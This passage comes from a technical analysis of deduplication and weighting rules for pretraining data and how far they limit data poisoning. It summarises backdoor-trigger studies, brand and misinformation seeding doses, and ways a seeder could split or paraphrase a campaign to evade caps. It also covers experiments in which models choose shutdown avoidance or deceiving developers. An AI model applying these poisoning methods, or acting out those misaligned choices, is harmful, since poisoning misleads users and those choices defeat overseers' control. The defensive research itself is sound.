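If the developer keeps the training set the same size, a rule meant to reduce repetition can lead to repeating documents that express the rarer view. Suppose A's 9,000 documents and B's 1,000 were the whole dataset and T stayed at 10,000. Square-root weighting would then require 7,500 documents from A and 2,500 from B, so the developer would have to use each of B's documents two and a half times on average.

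### Less weight for common wording

The closest equivalent for text to MetaCLIP's cap on a subject is SoftDedup, by He and colleagues, which lowers the weight of documents whose wording is common. It first trains a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. A document's commonness, p, is the geometric mean of the probabilities this model gives to its tokens, which keeps long documents from scoring lower just for being long. SoftDedup then sorts the documents by commonness, divides them into 20 bands, and gives each band a weight proportional to (1/p)ᵀ, where p is the commonness at a fixed point in the band. A higher exponent T penalises common wording more heavily.

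SoftDedup tested values of T that made the largest weight about two, five or ten times the smallest, and used the tenfold version for its main results. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 40 billion tokens. On lightly deduplicated web text, average accuracy on twelve tests was 36.8% with no reweighting, 37.4% after ordinary deduplication and 38.6% with SoftDedup. SoftDedup beat ordinary deduplication on ten of the tests. It did worse on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, which both ask for facts, but better on a third set of factual questions, so there is no clear pattern for factual recall. On strictly deduplicated text, models trained with SoftDedup predicted text as well as those trained without reweighting, after 26% to 39% fewer training steps.

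For a seeder, the tenfold limit matters more than the accuracy figures. A document in the most common band keeps about a tenth of the weight of one in the rarest band. If all ten thousand of the company's pages landed in the most common band, they would count as much as about a thousand pages in the rarest band, and doubling the number of pages would roughly double their total weight. SoftDedup therefore reduces the weight of a large cluster by at most about tenfold, whereas under a cap or a square root each extra document adds less and less.

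The discount may also apply to the wrong pages. The simple model processes only four tokens at a time, so a page made of stock phrases scores as common even if nobody has made its argument before. A seeder could avoid some of the discount by writing in an unusual style, but ordinary people who write plainly about libraries couldn't be expected to do the same.

### More weight for copied documents

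Several text datasets have rules that do the opposite. Like the K2-V2 team, their developers repeat documents that had many copies before deduplication.

*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) records the number of copies of each duplicated document in a collection of about five trillion tokens. The project's web page (hunterhector, *add eval results*) lists the weights. A document with 2 to 5 copies appears three times in training, one with 6 to 100 appears five times, one with 101 to 1,000 appears eight times, and one with more than 1,000 appears ten times. This produces a training set of more than 15 trillion tokens. The team chose these numbers by judgement after some small experiments. They used a few fixed levels instead of exact counts because a popular article and a piece of standard legal text can both appear thousands of times.

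This rule gives widely copied text more weight than keeping one document would. It still gives large clusters much less weight than counting every copy, and over much of its range it resembles a cube root, which would give 4.6 at 100 copies and 10 at 1,000. However, a document with two copies gets a weight of 3, which is more than it would have had if the developers had never removed duplicates.

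The same update reports that the weighted web text consistently outperformed FineWeb, a widely used dataset, but its own score files show mixed results. After 130,000 training steps, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was 72.6% with the weights, 70.3% with one copy of each document and 75.7% with FineWeb. The first two figures come from the same underlying documents, so comparing them shows the effect of the weights, which raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

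*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset covering more than a thousand languages, argues against giving the most copied documents the most weight. It bases the weights on the share of documents that its quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French and most of the other languages examined, the filters removed an above-average share of documents with no copies, a smaller share of those with a moderate number, and an above-average share of the most copied ones. The paper gives a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 to every size with a rate above the overall average, and interpolated weights to sizes with rates in between. Models with 1.46 billion parameters generally did better after this step, even in languages where removing duplicates had helped little.

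Under this rule a larger cluster can have less weight than a smaller one. Suppose supporters of free libraries copy their petition to ten thousand sites and opponents copy theirs to a few dozen. The opponents' petition could appear ten times in training and the supporters' once. No one could recover the original cluster sizes from the weights alone, because an unread page with no copies and a popular one with thousands can both have a weight of 1.

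In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) take a middle course with a 41-billion-token corpus of European Portuguese. They store optional weights with the documents. The weights rise with cluster size and then stop rising for very large clusters, which the researchers take to be spam or boilerplate. The American company Zyphra found support for this when it built its own dataset. The very large clusters it found mostly contained material such as repeated advertisements and licence templates, and one cluster of advertisements in an existing dataset held close to a million documents.

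The number of copies also depends on how often the crawler collects a page. The documentation for TxT360 gives an example of a page with 166 copies from 57 snapshots of the web, so many of those copies may be the same page collected again. The Portuguese archive's crawler visits some news sites daily and much of the general web only every three months, so a news article can build up many more copies than a blog post without anyone reposting it. This may do little harm when the count is used to judge quality, but it makes the count a poor measure of how many people chose to share a text.

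There is good evidence that the number of copies carries information that keep-one rules discard. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained seven-billion-parameter models on different selections of 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web dataset with many near-duplicates. The table gives the models' average scores on 22 tasks and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%.

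| Selection method | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy per group, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from everything | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of documents with at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Random sampling from the full dataset picks a document with fifty copies far more often than one with a single copy, but the sample is such a small part of the dataset that it seldom includes the same text twice. Random sampling beat the keep-one method by almost 14 points on MMLU, which suggests that the widely copied documents in this filtered data were better. Keeping whole groups also preserved the copy counts, but it did so by repeating the text, and it did worst of all.

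*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also finds that repetition harms models. When exact repeats made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 344 million parameters did no better, at the most damaging number of repeats, than one trained without repeats on about 67% of the computation. Moderate numbers of repeats did more damage than very low or very high ones. So a developer who wants a popular document to count for more would often do better to add similar documents than to repeat that one ten times. This is easy for a narrative cluster because its members differ in wording. The developer can give a common view more weight by including documents from more of the people who wrote about it.

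These teams all judged their rules by scores on standard tests. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't measure bias or diversity, and Fang and colleagues warn that resampling can contribute to bias and that developers should check for it. None of the results show whether a model trained on the weighted text could still tell a common opinion from a rare one.

Because the text rules are based only on wording, the mining company could even gain from them. Under the TxT360 rule, its ten thousand different paraphrases keep a total weight of 10,000. If the company instead writes five thousand and posts each one on two sites, the total rises to 15,000.

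## How far a cap reduces a seeder's influence

Under a cap of 1,000, the mining company's 10,000 pages count as 1,000. How much influence the company loses depends on how influence grows with the *dose*, the amount of seeded text that a model trains on. Researchers measure the dose either as a number of documents or as a share of all training tokens, and the loss depends heavily on which of the two determines influence.

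If a seeder's influence depends on the number of documents they publish, a cap works only when it is below the number they need, and a bigger corpus gives no extra protection. If it depends on those documents' share of the corpus, a fixed cap protects more as the corpus grows, because a thousand documents are a tenth as large a share of a corpus ten times the size. Influence could also depend on their share of the text about the question itself. In that case, the cap's effect on everyone else's documents matters too. In the example with views A and B, a cap of 1,000 raised the company's side from 10% to 50% before the company had published anything.

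For hidden triggers, the experiments so far point clearly to the number of documents. For beliefs and preferences the picture is more mixed.

### Triggers that nobody else writes about

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular string, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents paired a trigger with random tokens to teach the models to write nonsense after the trigger.

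The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor was not visibly less effective. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for each of the two smaller model sizes, and this made little difference either.

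They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, however. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data.

A cap of 1,000 or 5,000 documents per cluster would not affect an attacker who plants 250. Stopping that attacker would take a cap of around 100, which would give the sides equal weight in almost any dispute that people write much about. Weighting each cluster by the square root of its size works better here, because 250 documents would get a weight of about 16, and the attacker would need 10,000 to reach a weight of 100.

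It's unclear whether 250 poisoned documents at a sixteenth of their normal weight would have as little effect on a model as 16 at full weight. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text. Sampling fewer documents reduces the number of those steps, while lowering each document's weight does not, so sampling may be the safer way to apply a cap. Either way, the software must first recognise the documents as a cluster. The poisoned documents contain no claim or story, so a method that looks for narratives might not group them.

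Triggers need so few documents because only the attacker uses them. In the simplified case of two continuations, the probability of each is its share of the passages, and the attacker's share is 100% whether the corpus has ten billion tokens or ten trillion. The attacker needs just enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. The mining company has a harder task, because thousands of documents already say that the mine polluted the river.

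Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mechanism that fits these results. They solve exactly the case of a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, where the attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels. If the neuron works with fixed features, the strength needed scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature, as real networks do, the exponent is −1/4 and the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that cutting the amount of poisoned data hinders this kind of attacker less than a linear calculation would predict.

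In one experiment, diluting the seeded data increased its influence. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

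Clarke and colleagues explain this as a matter of contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name. They sum this up in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones (from 0 to 1), and a and c are constants that describe how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, the strength is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean ones are added. Cutting the poisoned examples to 1,000 with the same clean ones lowers the strength to 40%, and cutting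 them to 100 lowers it to 6%. So a low cap would still help in this model, even though a low share of poisoned data is no protection. In the experiment, the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples.

This finding is narrow. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. In the German experiment, clean data on unrelated tasks didn't produce it. Clarke and colleagues also used small models, mostly trained only a small set of added weights, and did not test pretraining. Their results don't suggest that diluting a campaign about a river would make it stronger.

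### Preferences between brands

The mining company wants to change the answer every user gets, without a trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) showed that this can work. Its models consistently favoured whichever product or false fact the seeded text had promoted. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reused three of the earlier paper's pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and varied the dose of seeded text and the size of the model.

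They pretrained models of five sizes on web text with seeded passages that praised one brand over the other, then trained them further as assistants on data with no seeded text. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without seeded text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the seeded text added at each dose, measured as a share of training tokens.

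| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Assistant, 0.001% | Assistant, 0.01% | Assistant, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

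Cutting the seeded share a hundredfold left 11.2 of the 19.0 points in the largest base model but only 3.0 of 18.6 in the smallest. Larger models may be easier to influence, but they also saw more seeded text at the same share, because Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. Converting the shares to token counts gives four pairs of results in which two models saw roughly the same number of seeded tokens at shares that differed tenfold.

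| Seeded tokens | Smaller model, larger share | Larger model, smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | +9.5 (65 million) | +11.1 (709 million) |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | +16.0 (150 million) | +11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | +18.6 (65 million) | +17.6 (709 million) |
| 5.2 to 6 million | +20.1 (150 million) | +18.7 (1.3 billion) |

The effects within each pair are less than five points apart, so the amount of seeded text predicts these results much better than its share does, even though brands, unlike triggers, have plenty of other text about them. But a larger model trains on more ordinary text about Renault and Citroën and may also learn more from each seeded passage, so these two differences may be cancelling out. Souly and colleagues could separate them by varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed, but Graf and colleagues did not run that test.

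These figures allow a rough estimate of a cap's effect. The seeded passages were about 40 words long, or some 50 tokens, so a dose of 0.1% for the largest model was about a million passages. A cap of 1,000 would remove 99.9% of them, leaving around 50,000 tokens. The smallest doses in the first table, 26,000 tokens for the 65-million model and 60,000 for the 150-million one, had effects of +3.0 and +4.7 points. If the same number of tokens has a similar effect on models of different sizes, the cap would reduce the effect of the seeded text from 19 points to perhaps 3 to 5, and a cap of 5,000 would reduce it to about 10. The estimate ignores the cap's effect on honest text about the same brands, and nobody has tested it directly.

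Assistant training reduced the effect by more than that in the largest model, to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, with no sign that more seeded text still meant more influence. Each score rests on only twenty held-out comparisons per pair of brands, so differences this small could well be noise. If the result held for commercial models, a cap would add little protection against this kind of seeding, because later training would already have removed most of the effect. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the test measured only which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability. A preference that this test misses could still appear in longer answers.

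Graf and colleagues also checked how much seeded text would remain after a standard data pipeline, and found that adding document-level deduplication made no difference. This kind of deduplication compares whole documents, so a cap built on it would miss seeded passages inside pages that are otherwise different. To catch them, a developer would have to group passages by what they claim.

The share of the corpus seems to matter for general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed C × εᵃ, where C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. This is odd because they also prove that the exponent is normally 2 in a well-behaved smooth model, which would mean that corrupting a tenth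 as many tokens does a hundredth of the damage.

The fractional exponents come from a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. If q describes how rare the extremes are, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the size of the problem, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 3, cutting the dose tenfold reduces the damage about fourfold in the first case and about 22-fold in the second, so a cap could help a lot or rather little. These results concern corrupted text and overall quality. The mining company's pages are fluent, and they might change a model's answers about the river without making it worse at predicting ordinary prose.

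### Questions with competing text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of text about a question that was false. They took pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on statements about 52 well-known facts, in styles from forum posts to encyclopedia entries. A chosen share of the statements gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

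When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. As a rough guide, if a campaign has raised the false side to 90% of the text and a cap brings the two sides back to an even split, false answers would fall from over 55% to around 30%. If there is no campaign and the false side has 10% of the text, the same cap would raise false answers from under 10% to around 30%.

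The models in this experiment had already learned the right answers, which may have helped keep false answers to around 30% when the new text was evenly split. Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. A model trained on capped text from the start would not have this advantage, and on a matter of opinion there may be no right answer to learn.

Some campaigns might be too small for a cap to reduce, even where competing text exists. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, all naming the wrong capital. When asked directly, the models then favoured the wrong capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. A cap of 1,000 would not have removed any of the statements. With 500 statements, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each.

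Direct answers don't fully measure influence, though. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picked a capital from their answers to yes-or-no questions. With 1,000 false statements per country, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. But in the two small models at 500 statements, some decisions moved to the false capital even for countries where the model still favoured the true one when asked directly. A developer who checked a cap with direct questions alone could therefore overestimate or underestimate a campaign's effect.

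They then used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages based on the posts, a model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. It often did so without repeating the inflated number. A hundred passages is below any cap discussed so far, but they made up 1.76% of a short run at the end of training, a far higher concentration than a campaign could expect in a web-scale corpus.

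### Stories about how AI behaves

A seeder could also try to change a model's character by publishing stories about what AI systems do. In the closest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For two of the models, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. For a third model, they removed most text about AI.

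They tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
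| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The same amount of added text moved the result by 6 points in one direction and by 36 in the other. Competing text may explain part of this difference. The web already has many stories about AI that turns on its makers, so adding more has little effect, while detailed accounts of AI that behaves well under pressure are rare. If so, a seeder would have the most influence with a story that few others tell, which is also where a cap would down-weight the least honest text.

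The effect of a cap here would depend almost entirely on how the software grouped the documents. Tice and colleagues had about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 scenarios. If the software put all the documents about AI systems behaving badly in one cluster, a cap of 1,000 would reduce more than seven million documents to 1,000. If it made one cluster per scenario, the same cap would keep 36% of them, and a cap of 5,000 would keep them all.

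The good portrayals had a lasting effect. After identical assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harmful effect of the bad portrayals did not last, and after assistant training the model that had trained on them throughout was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

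Timing mattered as well as quantity. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good portrayals in the last 1% of base training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. With roughly ten times as much of this text spread over all of training, the figure was 13.2%. A weighting rule based only on n does not account for timing, so developers may want stricter limits for the text they use last. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to shift larger models.

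Later training can also undo such effects with very little data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of documents about fictional dispatchers of trading ships. In some runs the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in others they sought the highest profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

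After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model followed it in 90% of the test cases where the motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. Across the experiments, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of document text. Yet the model could still recite the charter, and its answers expressed a preference for following rules. Someone who seeds a persona may therefore have little control over what a finished assistant does in situations that its developer trains for. A cap would matter more for situations that later training doesn't cover, and for the model's knowledge and statements.

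### Paraphrases and split clusters

Paraphrases probably act more like exact copies as models improve, as gradient measurements by Kazdan and colleagues suggest. Kazdan and colleagues also offer a way to think about how this affects a cap. They split the change each document makes to a model's parameters into a part shared by all documents with the same meaning and a part due to its particular wording. Over n documents, the shared parts add up in proportion to n. The wording parts point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as √n.

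Let ρ be the common part's fraction of the squared length of the whole change. For illustration, the common part is a tenth as long as the whole if ρ is 0.01, and half as long if ρ is 0.25. In both cases, a cap of 1,000 removes nine tenths of the common part of the company's ten thousand pages. But relative to the size of each page's total change, the thousand pages that remain have five times as much effect in the common direction when ρ is 0.25 as when it is 0.01. Since ρ appears to rise with capability, a cap tight enough for today's models may be too loose for later ones. Kazdan and colleagues measured this rise only indirectly, with translations and small edits, and they trained models on exact repeats to study the consequences.

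All of this assumes that the software finds the whole campaign and puts it in one cluster. The weakness that appeared when the company's pages formed ten clusters is a general one. Take any concave rule, meaning one where each extra document adds no more weight than the one before, and let an empty cluster have zero weight. If n documents fall into m equal clusters, each cluster has a weight of w(n/m), which for a concave rule is at least w(n)/m. Adding up the m clusters gives

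m × w(n/m) ≥ w(n)

Separate clusters together weigh at least as much as one large cluster of the same number of documents, and they weigh more unless the rule counts every document in full. The table shows the total weight of 10,000 documents.

| Rule | One cluster | Ten clusters | A hundred clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
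| log(1 + n) | 9 | 69 | 462 |
| Keep one | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Under the cap, a seeder who splits the text into ten clusters regains its full weight. In this table, the seeder never regains full weight under the other rules, but splitting can increase the weight by a larger factor under the two strictest. Splitting into a hundred clusters multiplies the weight by 10 under the cap and the square root, by about 50 under the logarithm, and by 100 if the developer keeps one document from each cluster.

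How easily a campaign splits across clusters depends on how varied its text is, and there is a little evidence that machine-written text is less varied than it looks. Kazdan and colleagues measured how similar each document in a large educational web corpus was to its nearest neighbour. As they added documents, the similarity rose slowly at first and then much faster. In a fully synthetic corpus, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the size at which it began in the web corpus. A seeder who generates ten thousand pages with a language model may therefore end up with fewer distinct stories than intended, though the evidence comes from a single synthetic corpus that wasn't propaganda.

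By the same measurements, honest writers' pages also get closer together as a corpus grows. With a fixed similarity threshold, more of these pages would fall into large clusters, and a fixed cap would discard more honest writing. A developer could tighten the threshold to protect these writers, but this would also split more campaigns into separate clusters.

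## Calibration after large clusters are down-weighted

Under a cap of 1,000, a model trained on the text about the river gives even odds that the mine polluted it, although nine in ten of the original documents state that it did. Whether this is an error depends on what the model's probabilities should match. *Calibration* is agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in a specified target. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, the target could be the raw web, the weighted training text, the views of some population or the truth.

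### What the probabilities should match

Training makes a model give each view a probability equal to its share of the total weight, because that minimizes the loss. For view A, that the mine polluted the river, this is 75% under a square root and 50% under the cap. A developer who tests the model on held-out text with the same weights will find no error in these probabilities. Compared with view A's 90% share of the raw web, however, the probability is 15 percentage points too low under the square root and 40 points too low under the cap.

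Testing on unweighted text would reveal the gap. On this question, a model that gives A 90% has the lowest possible average loss on that text. A model that gives A 75% has a loss 22% higher, and one that gives A 50% has more than twice the loss.

There is good evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and maths questions and sampled 50 answers to each. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models that answered without writing out their reasoning were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

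Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration by arguing that training removes errors that are easy to fix. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on all such answers would reduce the loss, so training should make that change. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They define calibration relative to a chosen distribution of questions and answers, so a model trained on reweighted text should be calibrated to that text.

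Later training can undo this calibration. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, supervised fine-tuning did little harm, but training on preferences between answers left the model significantly miscalibrated. A finished assistant's probabilities may therefore match neither the raw web nor the weighted text.

Models seem to divide their probability when they learn contradictory versions of a fact. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports on four small models fine-tuned on two conflicting versions of the same facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 43% and 41%, and the other three models were even closer to an equal split. Without the conflict, the models gave a single version 60% to 66%. A tight cap would create the same kind of conflict about a claim that the web largely agrees on.

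Someone who wants to know what people think needs to compare these figures with the share of people who hold the view. Suppose 70% of the people who live along the river believe that the mine polluted it. The raw web's 90% is then 20 points too high, the cap's 50% is 20 points too low, and the square root's 75% is 5 points too high. The square root comes closest only by luck, because nobody chose the exponent to match those residents' views. If 95% of them blamed the mine, the raw web's figure would be closest.

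*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people's word choices, though not their opinions, with predictions from Pythia models trained on the Pile with and without ordinary deduplication. It used 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and at least 100 people had completed each one with a word. The models trained on deduplicated text usually ranked people's answers better, but their probabilities were still far from people's. Even the best of them gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen.

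Calibration about truth makes sense only across many questions, because any single claim is either true or false. Suppose the web splits 90/10 on each of a thousand disputes, and the larger side is right in 900 of them. A model that matches the raw web gives the larger side 90% and is calibrated. Under square-root weighting, it gives 75% to claims that are true 90% of the time, so it is underconfident. Under a tight cap, it gives 50% to both sides of every dispute. Exactly one side is right each time, so half of the claims it rates at 50% are true and it is perfectly calibrated, but it has lost all the information in the text about which side is right. Kalai and Vempala (2024) give a similar example in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* of a forecaster who announces the year's average chance of rain every day and is always calibrated. A good calibration score on disputed claims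 therefore doesn't prove that a weighting rule has done no harm.

A change in apparent frequency might also affect what a model treats as true. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) asked three models to rate, from 0 to 100, how often people make statements of a given type. The ratings predicted how each model classified the statements when it checked their truth. This correlation doesn't show that changing the frequency would change the classification.

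### Correcting for altered frequencies

Researchers who train classifiers on unbalanced data have a standard way to adjust a model's probabilities afterwards. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Let x be the input, here a prompt, and y a possible answer. Let t(y) be the answer's frequency in training and f(y) its original frequency. Then

corrected P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × f(y)/t(y)

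The developer multiplies each answer's probability by the ratio of the answer's original frequency to its training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a prompt opens with phrases that are half as common in documents for A as in documents for B. A model trained with square-root down-weighting starts from odds of 3 to 1 for A, and the opening halves them to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability for A.

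| Step | View A | View B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Original frequency over training frequency | 90/75 = 1.2 | 10/25 = 0.4 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| After rescaling | 82% | 18% |

Under the cap of 1,000, the same prompt produces only 33% for A. The two factors are then 1.8 and 0.2, and the corrected answer is again 82%. Training on the raw text would also have given 82%, since halving odds of 9 to 1 leaves 4.5 to 1. So the correction can reverse the effect of even a tight cap, as long as the developer knows the original frequencies.

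Medical researchers have studied the effect of omitting this correction. They often rebalance patient records so that a model sees more cases of a rare outcome, such as death after surgery. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examined this practice with logistic regression. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites evidence that common forms of rebalancing made logistic regression overestimate patients' risks without improving its ability to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

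### Why the correction is harder for language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model can express a view in countless ways. A developer could still use the method of Nakkiran and colleagues by sampling many answers to a question, grouping them by view and correcting each group's share, but would also have to match the question to the right clusters. This might work for a survey question about the river, but is unlikely to work for a passing remark in a long answer about something else.

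The correction also assumes that weighting leaves the mix of text within each view unchanged. Random sampling from a single cluster satisfies this assumption, but SemDeDup violates it by keeping the documents least similar to a group's centre. Weighting several clusters separately can also violate it. Suppose A's 9,000 documents form one cluster of 8,100 about dead fish and another of 900 about court records. Weighting each cluster by the square root of its size gives them weights of 90 and 30, so court records rise from 10% to 25% of the text for A. The developer would then have to correct each cluster separately, including for prompts that fit both.

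Even with a fixed list of labels, the frequencies a model has absorbed can differ from the counts. Bhat and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 classes, the largest with 200 times as many pictures as the smallest, and tested it on equal numbers from each class. Its accuracy was 43.4% without a correction, 48.7% with a correction that used the class counts, and 49.6% with one that used frequencies estimated from the model's own predictions. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) studied a related adjustment that developers make during training. They note that theory supports the full adjustment only for unlimited data, and on most of their datasets a different strength worked better. A real model therefore can't be expected to restore a 90/10 split exactly.

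Calibration requires the original frequencies. A developer can recover them from the weighted text if each cluster's size was reduced to its square root, but needs stored counts if cluster sizes were tightly capped. Penedo and colleagues, for example, save the size of each group of near-duplicates with the document they keep, so that they can later "rehydrate" the dataset. But these sizes cover only near-copies, so ten thousand separately worded letters about libraries would mostly have a stored size of 1.

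A developer can also estimate training frequencies from a finished model. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, do this for CLIP. They take labelled pictures of each class and record the average probability that the model gives to every class. These averages form a matrix P, and the estimated frequencies q are the solution to q = Pq. Correcting for these frequencies, and combining the result with a fine-tuned model, raised accuracy on a standard image test by 1.5 percentage points. The method recovers the frequencies that the model trained on, so it wouldn't help a developer who had thrown away the original counts. After a tight cap, the estimate for the two views about the river would be 50/50, however uneven the split on the web had been.

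### Restoring the counts restores the campaign

Correcting a model to match the raw web also restores any influence the weighting rule took from a seeder. After the mining company adds its 10,000 paraphrases, a cap of 1,000 keeps B at 50%, but the correction raises it to 55%, its share of the raw web. If the company publishes a million paraphrases, the correction raises B from 50% to 99%.

A model that matches the frequencies of views on the raw web will also reflect the campaign, because the campaign is part of the raw web. But the formula works with any target frequencies, so a developer who knew when the campaign began could use the earlier counts, which would return B to 10%. Survey results or counts of independent sources could also serve as the target, and a later section discusses keeping such records. The safety of the correction depends on the choice of target, and the stored number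 of documents is a poor target wherever somebody has been planting documents.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Being calibrated to text can itself cause a language model to make false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They call plausible but false statements of this kind hallucinations.

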